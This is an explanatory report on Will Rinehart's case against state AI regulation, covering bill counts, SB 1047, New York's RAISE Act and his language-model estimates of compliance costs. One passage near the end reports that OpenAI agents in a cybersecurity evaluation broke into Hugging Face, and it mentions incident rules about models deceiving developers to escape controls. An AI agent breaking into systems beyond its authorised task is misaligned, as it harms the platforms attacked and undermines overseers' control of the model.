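# Will Rinehart's analysis of state AI bills, from California's SB 1047 to the Colorado AI Act

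## Who Will Rinehart is, and how many state AI bills there are

Will Rinehart is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington. Since 2024 he has argued against broad state regulation of artificial intelligence. AEI takes no institutional positions, so these arguments are his own. He studies the political economy of technology, and the biography in PYMNTS's *Written By Will Rinehart* lists work on diagnostic tests, federal agency guidance and the CHIPS and Science Act as well as AI. He also serves as an expert in a working group of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian legal organization. He wrote the newsletter Techne for The Dispatch, an online magazine, and later his own newsletter, Exformation.

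Rinehart treats regulation as one of the costs of adopting a new technology. *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, his testimony to the Joint Economic Committee of Congress on November 18, 2025, begins with the history of electricity. American factories started to electrify in the 1890s, but electricity did not overtake steam until around 1920, because owners had to rebuild plants that already worked well. Firms switch only when the expected gain exceeds both the price of the technology and the disruption of changing over. Rinehart sees AI as being at an early stage of the same process. In September 2025, 9.9 percent of American businesses used it to produce goods or services, up from 3.7 percent two years before. He argues that badly designed rules would make adoption harder, and he calls the cost of complying with many states' laws an "invisible tax" on research, hiring and product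 development.

Rinehart argues that existing law already constrains AI through consumer protection, liability for injuries, intellectual property, product recalls and insurance, a point he credits to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute. He also argues that broad state mandates cost more than officials admit, citing Colorado's rising budget estimates and some calculations of his own, made with language models. He calls the proliferation of state laws "the single biggest risk to AI innovation" and therefore wants Congress to pass a narrow federal preemption law, which would override state laws on the same subject.

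Rinehart concedes that the status quo is imperfect, and wants lawmakers to clarify old laws before they write new ones. The list of existing laws shows that there is no legal vacuum, but not that an injured person would win in court or that a lawsuit after the fact is an adequate answer to a very large disaster. Much of the disagreement over state bills is about those two questions.

### Two families of bill

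The bills he attacks fall into two families, which have different targets and impose different kinds of duty.

Frontier-model bills aim to prevent catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the crippling of a power grid. A frontier model is one of the most capable and expensive AI models of its time, and a bill usually identifies such models by the computing power used in training, the cost of training or the developer's revenue. The developer, the firm that builds the model, typically has to write a safety plan, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Examples include California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act.

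Automated-decision bills address discrimination that results from using software to make, or help a person make, consequential decisions, such as whether someone gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical treatment, and on what terms. This algorithmic discrimination can be either unlawful different treatment of a protected group or an unlawful impact on it. The bills usually bind deployers, the firms that use the software, as well as developers, so the duties can reach an employer or landlord that has never trained a model. According to an article in Lawfare, dozens of states have floated such measures, and a working group of lawmakers from more than 45 states coordinated the leading ones. Colorado passed the best-known example in 2024.

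Rinehart objects to both because they impose general duties before anyone has shown a specific harm. In *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024), he argued from a decade of privacy law that such rules impose serious costs on the technology sector, so legislators should match their solutions to "clearly established harms." Supporters of frontier-model bills reject that test. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, concluded from the same decade that governments had let new technologies grow unchecked without evaluating the risks.

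### What the totals count

Most news coverage of state AI policy quotes the number of bills introduced. Introducing a bill means filing it, which commits nobody but the sponsors. The bill passes when the legislature approves it, normally in both chambers, and trackers call it "enrolled" once the final text is ready for the governor. It becomes law when the governor signs it or, in most states, lets the deadline pass without acting. A veto usually kills it, so a bill that has passed may not become law. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) reported in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that, in mid-September 2026, California's legislature had passed a bill forbidding employers to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire workers, but Governor Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign it.

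The share of introduced bills that become law also varies by state. *2026 State Session Recap Report* (Van Erven, 2026), written for the data company FiscalNote, covers legislation on every subject. It found that New Jersey had enacted 280 of 9,742 bills (2.9 percent) by August 17, 2026, while Colorado had enacted 436 of 626 (about 70 percent).

Rinehart has made little use of bill totals. In May 2024 he counted 31 AI regulation bills before California's legislature. In his 2025 testimony he referred to "countless states" but gave no national number. The national figures come from other sources, chiefly two trackers.

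The first count comes from MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for paying clients. It counted fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* reports 634 bills introduced and 99 enacted in 2024, then 1,208 introduced and 144 enacted in 2025. These counts use a very broad definition of "AI-related." MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains that the term covers study committees, budget items, money for teaching people to use AI, self-driving cars and facial recognition, as well as bills written to help the industry, such as those creating a "right to compute."

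The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which serves the legislatures, also tracks state AI bills. In June 2025, Poynter (2025) cited its count of more than 1,000 bills filed and at least 75 measures adopted in 28 states. By March 20, 2026, NCSL's tracker listed over 800 bills from 44 states and the District of Columbia for the new session, according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

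In that same month MultiState counted 1,561 bills from 45 states. The two trackers' totals differed by a factor of almost two, even though they covered nearly the same legislatures. Part of the gap may come from bills held over from 2025, which 23 states allow, and part from MultiState's broad definition. Engine, a group that speaks for startups, published the latest total for 2026, more than 1,500 bills in 45 states, in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (August 2026). That total is so close to MultiState's March figure that it is probably not a separate count.

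Counts that use narrower criteria are far smaller. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) counted only bills that could directly or indirectly affect how private companies develop or deploy AI, and found 210 in 42 states, of which 20 had passed or become law. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025) counted 260 measures by June 27, of which 22 had passed. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), arguing against the headline total, cited a tracker from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) that covers only bills governing private-sector AI in general. The tracker listed 56 bills, of which 6 had passed.

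| Count for 2025 | What it includes | Introduced | Passed or enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything AI-related, broadly defined | 1,208 | 144 |
| Brookings, to June 27 | Measures related to AI | 260 | 22 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills affecting private development or deployment | 210 | 20 |
| IAPP, cited by the Consumer Federation of America | General rules for private-sector AI | 56 | 6 |

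The number of bills has still grown under any of these definitions. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026) cites NCSL figures showing that bills on private-sector AI alone rose from 86 in 2023 to 589 in 2025. That nearly sevenfold increase is about as steep as the rise in MultiState's much looser total.

### How many of the bills would bind an AI company

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress cited the figure of "1,000+" bills as they tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, suspected that the figure combined different kinds of things. In a note on the forum LessWrong titled *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, he asked how many of the bills were copies of one another and how many had passed. Readers seemed interested, so he went through the bills himself,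 along with other people's analyses.

In *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, Adler found that roughly 40 percent of the bills did not seem to be about AI. Of the rest, roughly 90 percent put no specific requirements on AI developers, and some helped the industry. About 80 percent of state bills never become law. He concluded that perhaps 40 proposed bills a year matter for frontier AI development, and that most of those will fail.

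The percentages are rounded judgments, but they are consistent with one another. Of 1,000 bills, 600 concern AI and 60 of those put requirements on developers, which is compatible with his figure of 40. If one in five of the 60 passed, about a dozen would become law that year. MultiState's breakdown of the 144 laws enacted in 2025 also suggests that few bills become laws regulating AI developers. By its count, 67 dealt with deepfakes, 27 contained no mandate, 22 bound only government bodies, and 28 placed specific mandates on private developers or deployers. Those 28 are 2.3 percent of the bills introduced.

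Adler asked what a bill requires of *developers*, so a bill that binds only the hospitals, insurers or employers using AI falls in his 90 percent, even though it may be expensive for them. Such costs are half of Rinehart's complaint. Adler's breakdown is therefore good evidence about frontier-model bills but weak evidence about automated-decision bills.

Some doubt about the headline number comes from Rinehart's own side. In *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later*, an AEI article, Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) reported that a fifth of the 2025 bills concerned governments' own use of AI, and judged that states "appear to be moving cautiously."

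Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser whom Rinehart has quoted with approval, went further in *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (January 2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless, setting up study committees or punishing people who spread AI-generated child pornography. But he thought this was no longer true. Two weeks into 2026, he could no longer keep up with the substantive bills, which covered liability, pricing, chatbots, child safety and professional licensing, and often took several incompatible approaches to the same topic. A Tennessee bill would have made it a serious felony to train a model that can form an emotional relationship with a user. A New York bill would have required developers of generative AI to publish the web address of every source of their training data.

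The laws enacted in the session only partly support Ball. The bills had become more serious, as he said, but fewer became law. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) counted 109 AI laws enacted in 29 states by July 1, down from 121 in 39 states by the same date in 2025. Many were substantive. Fourteen regulated companion chatbots, and at least six restricted how health insurers use AI. But broad bills against algorithmic discrimination, which Ball had called awful, suffered a "near total collapse", and only Illinois was close to enacting a new frontier-model law.

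### Whether a few large states can bind the country

Defenders of Rinehart's position can reasonably reply that the number of laws hardly matters if one of them comes from California. Rinehart himself argued in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* that any comprehensive AI regulation passed in California "will likely become the de facto national standard", because so many AI companies have their headquarters in the state and its market is so large. The article names New York as the other state that sets the baseline. Ball made a similar argument in Hyperdimensional, writing that where states settle on a few competing frameworks, the strictest generally becomes the national rule, as has happened with data privacy.

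The claim is persuasive for frontier models. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it is unlikely to keep one safety plan for California and another for Texas. OpenAI accepted this when it endorsed an Illinois bill that follows the California and New York requirements and adds outside audits from 2028. Engine reports that the company called the process a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set a standard that the rest of the market follows.

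The case is less clear for automated decisions. A national employer can follow one procedure when it fires someone in California and another in Texas, as employers already do with much of labor law. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favors light regulation of technology, told Reason that the California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions were forcing companies to re-engineer products nationwide. A count of bills can't show how often that happens.

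The argument that California's law becomes the national standard is also in tension with the complaint about a patchwork. If companies everywhere follow California's law, they face one strict rule rather than fifty conflicting ones, and the objection has to be that the rule is a bad one. Rinehart's testimony combines the two claims when he warns of a patchwork that will "calcify into a de facto national regime." Both could be true of different subjects, or companies could end up having to meet the strictest provisions of each state's law. But the patchwork complaint needs examples of state laws that actually conflict, and these are scarce.

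*Patchwork or Consensus*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, found a growing consensus among the state AI laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Adler had asked critics to name the contradictions directly. Rinehart comes closest in the Reason article when he says the RAISE Act creates "redundant and potentially contradictory requirements", but he means requirements within a single New York law.

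## The case against SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

Rinehart's case against frontier-model bills began with SB 1047, which California's legislature debated through the spring and summer of 2024. The bill changed a good deal between his first article on it in May and his second in September, so some of his objections apply only to the earlier text.

### What SB 1047 required

In May the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or single arithmetic steps. No model had reached that level at the time. Rinehart cited estimates that GPT-4 had used about a fifth as many operations and Google's Gemini Ultra about half as many. The bill also covered models that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with that many operations. Rinehart objected that this "similar performance" clause would cover smaller and smaller models, such as the compact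 ones Microsoft was developing.

A developer had to write a safety protocol, build in a way to shut the model down, and refrain from training it if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A new Frontier Model Division would issue guidance that developers had to implement. Fines were 10 percent of the cost of training for a first violation and 30 percent for each later one, and the attorney general could ask a judge to order the model deleted.

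The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) was narrower. It covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. A company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it further on new data) became responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. From 2027, a state agency could change the number of operations but not the $100 million floor.

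Before training, the developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a redacted safety protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm": mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or comparably serious harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

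The 10 and 30 percent fines remained, but only for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, the maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the attorney general could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. That overstates the change, because the final text still let the attorney general seek an injunction over any violation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it that way too in *Guide to SB 1047*.

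The amendments met several of Rinehart's May objections. They removed the similar-performance clause, the ban on training, the Frontier Model Division and the explicit power to seek deletion. They also required developers to *consider* official guidance instead of implementing it. They kept the shutdown duty, the customer-identification rule and the reasonableness standard, and made outside audits compulsory. Rinehart (2024), in *California’s SB 1047 Moves Closer to Changing the AI Landscape*, judged that the requirements for covered models had not substantially changed. That is fair for the safety protocol, but the amendments did substantially change who was covered and when the state could fine developers.

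### Free speech and customer records

Rinehart thought much of the bill probably violated the First Amendment, because courts have treated software as speech. He relied on two cases from the 1990s disputes over government limits on exporting encryption software. In *Bernstein*, which he called the benchmark, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged those limits. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for him in May 1999.

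The court withdrew that opinion in September 1999, when its judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel (order by Chief Judge Hug, 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government loosened the regulations before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to the district court in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. A judge dismissed it in 2003. The opinion Rinehart cited is still useful for its reasoning, but courts don't have to follow it.

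The other case, *Junger v. Daley*, is sounder law but supports his argument less. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and Rinehart quoted that holding. But the court also said that judges should consider what the code can do, and it applied intermediate scrutiny. A regulation can pass that test if, among other things, it serves an important or substantial government interest. Preventing mass casualties would surely count as one. The harder question would be whether the bill restricted more speech than it needed to.

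Both plaintiffs wanted to publish code that other people would read. Training a model, by contrast, mainly produces numerical weights, which nobody reads for their ideas. On training, Rinehart relied on John Villasenor of Brookings, who argued that a company has a First Amendment right to train on data it obtained lawfully. Villasenor called the argument untested.

Rinehart also wrote that mandating a "killswitch" inherently involves the First Amendment. But the final bill required only that developers be able to stop training and shut down the copies they controlled, which restricts how a machine runs and leaves its owner free to publish. The speech argument looks stronger against the ban on releasing a model judged too risky, which could have stopped a developer from publishing its weights, and against the duty to publish a safety protocol, which compels speech. The bill was vetoed, so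 no court ruled on these arguments.

His second, narrower legal objection concerned the bill's requirements for operators of large computing clusters. They had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and provide "appropriate records" to the attorney general on request. Rinehart cited Kevin Bankston, a specialist in technology law, who thought this appeared to violate the Stored Communications Act, a federal law under which the government generally needs a subpoena or court order to get customer records from service providers.

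If those records included customers' identities, the objection looks right. But it does not cover the duty to collect the information, and the final text provided that the chapter would not apply where federal law preempted it. A successful challenge would probably have ended the state's access on request and left the rest of the bill intact.

### How much care is reasonable

The bill's central duty was to take "reasonable care" against critical harm, and Rinehart argued that such standards are notoriously hard to define. He illustrated the problem with a comment from a reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, who applied the Learned Hand formula, a classic statement of negligence law. Under the formula a person must take a precaution if

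B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and L is the loss from that accident. The commenter set L at $100 trillion, roughly the value of the world economy, and P at 10 percent, as a guess at the chance that AI destroys everything. The product is $10 trillion, so any precaution costing less would be obligatory. Rinehart called the result absurd but thought it was what happens when legislators write such ideas into law.

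The multiplication is correct, but P should be the risk that the particular precaution would remove, and the example uses 10 percent, the whole risk from all AI. The calculation works only for a single measure that makes AI perfectly safe. If a better test lowered the chance of catastrophe from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, the formula would justify spending up to 0.001 × $100 trillion, or $100 billion. For a measure that removed one chance in a million, the limit would be $100 million. The $10 trillion is the limit for all the world's precautions combined, and one developer's share would be smaller.

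Part of Rinehart's worry still applies because these sums are enormous. With losses that large, the formula can require expensive precautions against tiny risks, and nobody knows the probabilities well enough to say which ones. The commenter conceded that the question would not come up in court in this form, since a catastrophe on that scale would leave nobody to sue.

Supporters replied that the standard was not new. Brookings argued that developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, the law of civil injuries, and that the bill largely clarified what this meant for frontier models. The Senate Judiciary Committee cited the relevant California statute, which makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of "ordinary care or skill." Lawmakers had adopted "reasonable care" late in the process to replace "reasonable assurance," which had far less precedent. The final text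 also listed what courts should consider: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

This is a good answer to the charge that the duty had no limit, but it is less useful to a company lawyer who wants to know in advance whether a particular release is legal, because the four factors were "relevant but not conclusive." The bill also went beyond tort law, which mostly operates after someone has been hurt, by letting the state seek an injunction beforehand.

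Rinehart accused the bill's best-known online supporters, Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, of being naive about how agencies expand their powers. His best example was a clause requiring sellers of computing power to publish uniform prices. Mowshowitz wondered why it banned discrimination that was already illegal. Rinehart recognized it as rate regulation, the kind telephone companies had fought over for decades. Lawmakers later removed the clause.

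### A contested danger, and whose job it is

Beyond the legal points, Rinehart objected that the whole bill rested on the assumption that advanced models will pose a threat, which "remains highly contested." If they are that dangerous, he added, the federal government, not California, should regulate them.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) gave the supporters' response in its analysis of the June version. It cited a statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cited a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. The committee thought GPT-4 was unlikely to be capable of a critical harm and conceded that models at the 10^26 threshold might be harmless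 too. But it called the requirements "not onerous," since they applied only to very expensive models and mostly matched what developers already claimed to do.

Signatures on a statement don't prove a danger exists, and Rinehart is right that experts disagreed. But a duty to test a model is a natural response to not knowing whether it is dangerous, so that disagreement is a better argument against the penalties and the release ban than against the assessments.

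The federal argument is reasonable in principle, since a biological attack would not stop at the state line, but in 2024 Congress had passed nothing. Combined with the doubt about the danger, the argument also rules out state action in every case, because a small risk would need no law and a large one would need a federal law. States have since supplied much of the content for federal proposals. A 2026 draft bill in Congress contains transparency and incident-reporting rules similar to those of California and New York, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reported that OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the state laws into a federal law that overrides them.

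### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

SB 1047 passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, according to Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, which draws on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Elon Musk's xAI supported it, as did Anthropic after amendments. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

Newsom also opposed SB 1047, but his reasons only partly overlap with Rinehart's. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based only on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He warned that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. Like Rinehart, he wanted rules based on evidence. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he explicitly rejected the views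 that there was no problem to solve and that the state had no role. He did not mention free speech, customer records or the reasonableness standard, so his veto does not endorse Rinehart's legal arguments.

Rinehart and Newsom also made opposite criticisms of SB 1047. Rinehart had complained in May that the similar-performance clause would catch small models. Lawmakers deleted the clause, and Newsom then faulted the bill for leaving small models out.

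Alexander doubted that anyone sincerely held Newsom's position, since opponents had demanded that the bill exempt small developers. He considered a more generous reading, that the state should regulate uses of AI rather than models, but replied that a terrorist group adapting a model for an attack would not comply with California's rules. In a California State Senate press release, Wiener complained that the message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Still, the threshold problem is real, and two years later the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) still warned that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models.

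### The objections to the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, closely resembled SB 1047 at first. In June 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) criticized a version that covered models costing $100 million or more to train. That version required safety protocols, outside audits and five years of test records, and it forbade the release of unreasonably risky models. Fines were 5 percent of computing costs for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. Rinehart's figure of $5 million to $15 million is right for a $100 million model, but the fines for a billion-dollar model would be ten times as large.

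He called the bill's aim admirable and made a more practical case than he had against SB 1047. He also used language models to estimate the hours of compliance work. He mainly argued that AI models are the wrong place to apply control. For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, he argued, the real risk is access to dangerous precursor materials. Drawing on the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, he said that training a model to refuse bad requests does little to stop a determined attacker. Leading companies had therefore moved to external safeguards, such as content filters, human oversight and live monitoring.

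Controlling materials is worthwhile, but the model still matters because an attacker needs to know what to do with them, and a cyberattack requires no materials. The point about external safeguards is sound engineering, but it counts against the law only if the law dictates how to make a model safe. The developer usually runs the filters and could list them in its safety protocol. But if the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. Brookings noted that people could strip the built-in safeguards from the open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. The developer's last chance to control such a model is therefore when it decides whether to publish the weights.

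Rinehart also saw a contradiction in requiring both an audit and a reasonableness test: "Either the audit is thorough enough to flag unreasonable risks or it isn't." But the two can measure different things, since an auditor can confirm that a company fully followed its protocol even if the protocol was poor. SB 1047 addressed this by requiring developers to assess the risk that following the protocol would not be enough. Rinehart also asked why a company with working protocols should keep records for five years. Investigators would need those records if the protocols turned out not to have worked. His objection to the burden is stronger, because a developer could pay for an audit, pass it, and still have no assurance that its release was lawful. Lawmakers could have fixed this by giving a clean audit some legal weight.

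### What California and New York enacted

After the veto, state legislators moved from liability toward transparency, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* (2025) summarizes the law's definition of catastrophic risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage.

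New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," which is close to Rinehart's complaint about vague standards. Amendments she signed in March 2026 rewrote the act to resemble SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

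| | SB 1047 as passed, 2024 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Over 10^26 operations; fuller duties from $500 million in revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No ban; large developers publish how they manage the risk |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None; large developers describe their use of outside evaluators |
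| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours (15 days under SB 53) |
| Fines | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | From $1 million, then up to $3 million |

New York's amendments to the RAISE Act dropped the reasonableness test for releases, the compulsory audits and the percentage fines, all of which Rinehart had criticized. They also gave New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, a power SB 53 gives no California agency. Anyone who shares his worry about agencies stretching their authority should find this the most troubling part of the law.

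In *Regulating the Frontier*, an AEI report published in October, Rinehart's colleague Bailey (2026) defended mandated transparency as "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. By then Illinois had enacted a law of this type. Bailey's view conflicts with Rinehart's position that legislators should wait for clearly established harms, but it isn't a defense of SB 1047, whose release ban and fines went well beyond disclosure.

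### The danger after the events of 2026

Rinehart's premise that the danger is contested was easier to defend in 2024, when he quoted with approval Dean Ball's remark that the bill's references to models autonomously breaking the law were "the stuff of science fiction." In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to an August report by the independent evaluator METR. A person who did the same would probably have committed a crime. Three months before the break-in, Anthropic had limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because of a leap in its hacking ability.

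Neither event was a catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 addressed, and neither provides much evidence about biological weapons, where Rinehart's argument about materials still applies. But dangerous hacking ability and unauthorized action by AI agents are no longer hypothetical, and legislators looking for an established harm can now cite one. People still dispute how bad such harms could get and whether state laws would prevent them.

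The evidence on that last point is mixed. Anthropic chose to hold back its model, which supports Rinehart's view that companies act without being told to. But nothing obliged a competitor to do the same, which fits Wiener's reply that voluntary commitments are unenforceable. The break-in happened during testing, so a law covering only public releases would not have applied. The amended RAISE Act, however, requires large developers to report regularly on catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

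It is less clear whether a developer would have to report a similar break-in as an incident. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the RAISE Act, an incident must generally involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* found that OpenAI had not reported a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and suggested that uncertainty about the scope of Europe's reporting duty was part of the reason.

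## Estimating compliance costs with language models, 2025

Rinehart's other main complaint about state AI bills is that they cost more than officials admit, and in 2025 he began using language models to estimate how much more. A legislature's fiscal note covers only the cost to government, so lawmakers can vote on a bill without any official estimate of its cost to private firms.

### How the method works

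Rinehart tells a model such as Claude or ChatGPT to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to a rule, and asks how many hours of work the rule would take in the first year and in each later year. He multiplies the hours by an hourly wage to get the cost to one firm, and multiplies that by the number of firms. He then adds up ten years of costs, discounting them by 2 percent a year, so that $100 due in ten years counts as about $82 today. If N is the number of firms, w the wage and h the hours in each year, then

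total cost = N × w × (h₁/1.02 + h₂/1.02² + … + h₁₀/1.02¹⁰).

The hours are the only part of the formula that needs a language model and the hardest part to check. Rinehart was encouraged by a 2024 paper in which Park and colleagues used models to simulate 1,052 real people. But they based each simulation on an interview with the person and then measured how well the simulation matched that person. Rinehart's compliance officers are invented, and he had no records of the hours real firms spent.

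### California's privacy rules and a federal reporting rule

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) first tried the method in March on three rules that already had official cost estimates. Two were new rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act. One requires firms to assess the risks of some uses of personal data, and the other requires them to tell consumers about automated decision systems and let them opt out. The third, a proposed federal rule, would require developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter.

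| Hours per firm | Official | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Federal reporting, first year | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than officials had. This is true for later years, where all three models exceeded California's figures, although ChatGPT's 40 to 150 hours for automated decisions overlaps heavily with the official 36 to 108. But it is wrong for the first year, where ChatGPT's ranges for both California rules started below the official figures and its single estimate for the federal rule was also lower.

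The official numbers are also weakest for the later years, and Rinehart has good reason to distrust them. California's economists asked people in the industry about the first year of risk assessments, but assumed that later years would cost 15 to 30 percent as much. For the rule on automated decisions, even the first-year hours came from the economists' "own understanding" of how it compared with the other rules.

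The federal agency estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year for "between zero and 15 companies." Rinehart divided by 15, which gives the lowest possible burden per company. With five companies, it would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

None of this shows that officials systematically underestimate compliance costs. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one federal paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Agreement among the models is also weak evidence, because much of their training text is the same and they could share the same bias.

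### The ten-year totals are about ten times too high

California's economists valued the time spent on risk assessments at $56.40 an hour, the average wage for a clerk, a compliance officer and a lawyer. At 120 hours, that is $6,768 per firm. They then averaged three scenarios, in which 25, 50 or 100 percent of the 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law would have to comply, and estimated a total cost of $207 million for the first year and $31 million to $62 million for each later year.

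Even without discounting, these costs total at most $765 million over ten years ($207 million in the first year and $62 million in each of the next nine). Rinehart gives a discounted total of $4 billion to $7 billion. For automated decisions, the official inputs are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year afterwards, or at most $3.1 billion over ten years. Rinehart gives $18 billion to $28 billion.

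The same gap appears in his preferred scenario, in which all 52,326 businesses comply at official wages. The table applies the formula above to each case. It assumes 300 hours, the middle of the official range, for automated decisions in the all-firms scenario.

| Ten-year discounted cost | Recalculated | As published |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official average | $0.45–0.70 billion | $4.4–7.0 billion |
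| Risk assessments, all firms | $0.77–1.2 billion | $7.6–12.0 billion |
| Automated decisions, official average | $1.8–2.8 billion | $18–28 billion |
| Automated decisions, all firms | $3.1–4.8 billion | $31–49 billion |

Every published total is almost exactly ten times the recalculated one, which suggests a single mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or multiplying by ten years twice. An unusual discounting method would not explain the difference, because even if the risk assessments cost $62 million a year forever, the discounted total would be only about $3.3 billion. Rinehart's September article quotes his March explanation of discounting but does not correct the totals.

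The mistake also affects the dollar figures based on the models' hours. Rinehart uses Claude's and Grok's estimates to put the cost of risk assessments at $47.3 billion to $74.1 billion. Multiplying those hours by the official wage and all 52,326 firms gives about $4.7 billion to $7.3 billion.

The official and model totals are both too high by the same factor, so this error doesn't affect the ratio between them. But Rinehart also overstates the ratio when he says that Claude's and Grok's costs are ten times the official ones. He compares the models' costs for all 52,326 firms with official costs for an average of about 30,500. With the same number of firms on both sides, the models' costs are about six times the official ones.

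Rinehart's preference for the all-firms scenario is also doubtful. He argues that all covered businesses will eventually have to comply, but the official scenarios concern how many businesses will be *subject* to the two rules. A company that never uses software for significant decisions has no such decisions to disclose, so the 100 percent scenario is an upper limit and a poor central estimate.

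Rinehart called all these estimates "heroic" and described the models' answers as a gut check. He also said the costs might be justified. Those caveats are fair for the estimated hours, but they don't apply to an arithmetic error.

### The RAISE Act in proportion

In June 2025 Rinehart used leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act, which then covered models costing at least $100 million to train, and estimate the work needed to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He described the first-year figure as effectively a full-time employee. A full-time job is about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year range is roughly half to one and a third full-time jobs.

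At $150 an hour, 2,810 hours cost about $420,000, or 0.4 percent of the cost of training the cheapest covered model. Ten years of compliance at the top of both ranges would cost about $2.6 million before discounting. These figures exclude an outside auditor's fee and the revenue lost if a release is delayed, either of which could be larger. But the cost of staff time is a weak argument against a law aimed at companies of this size.

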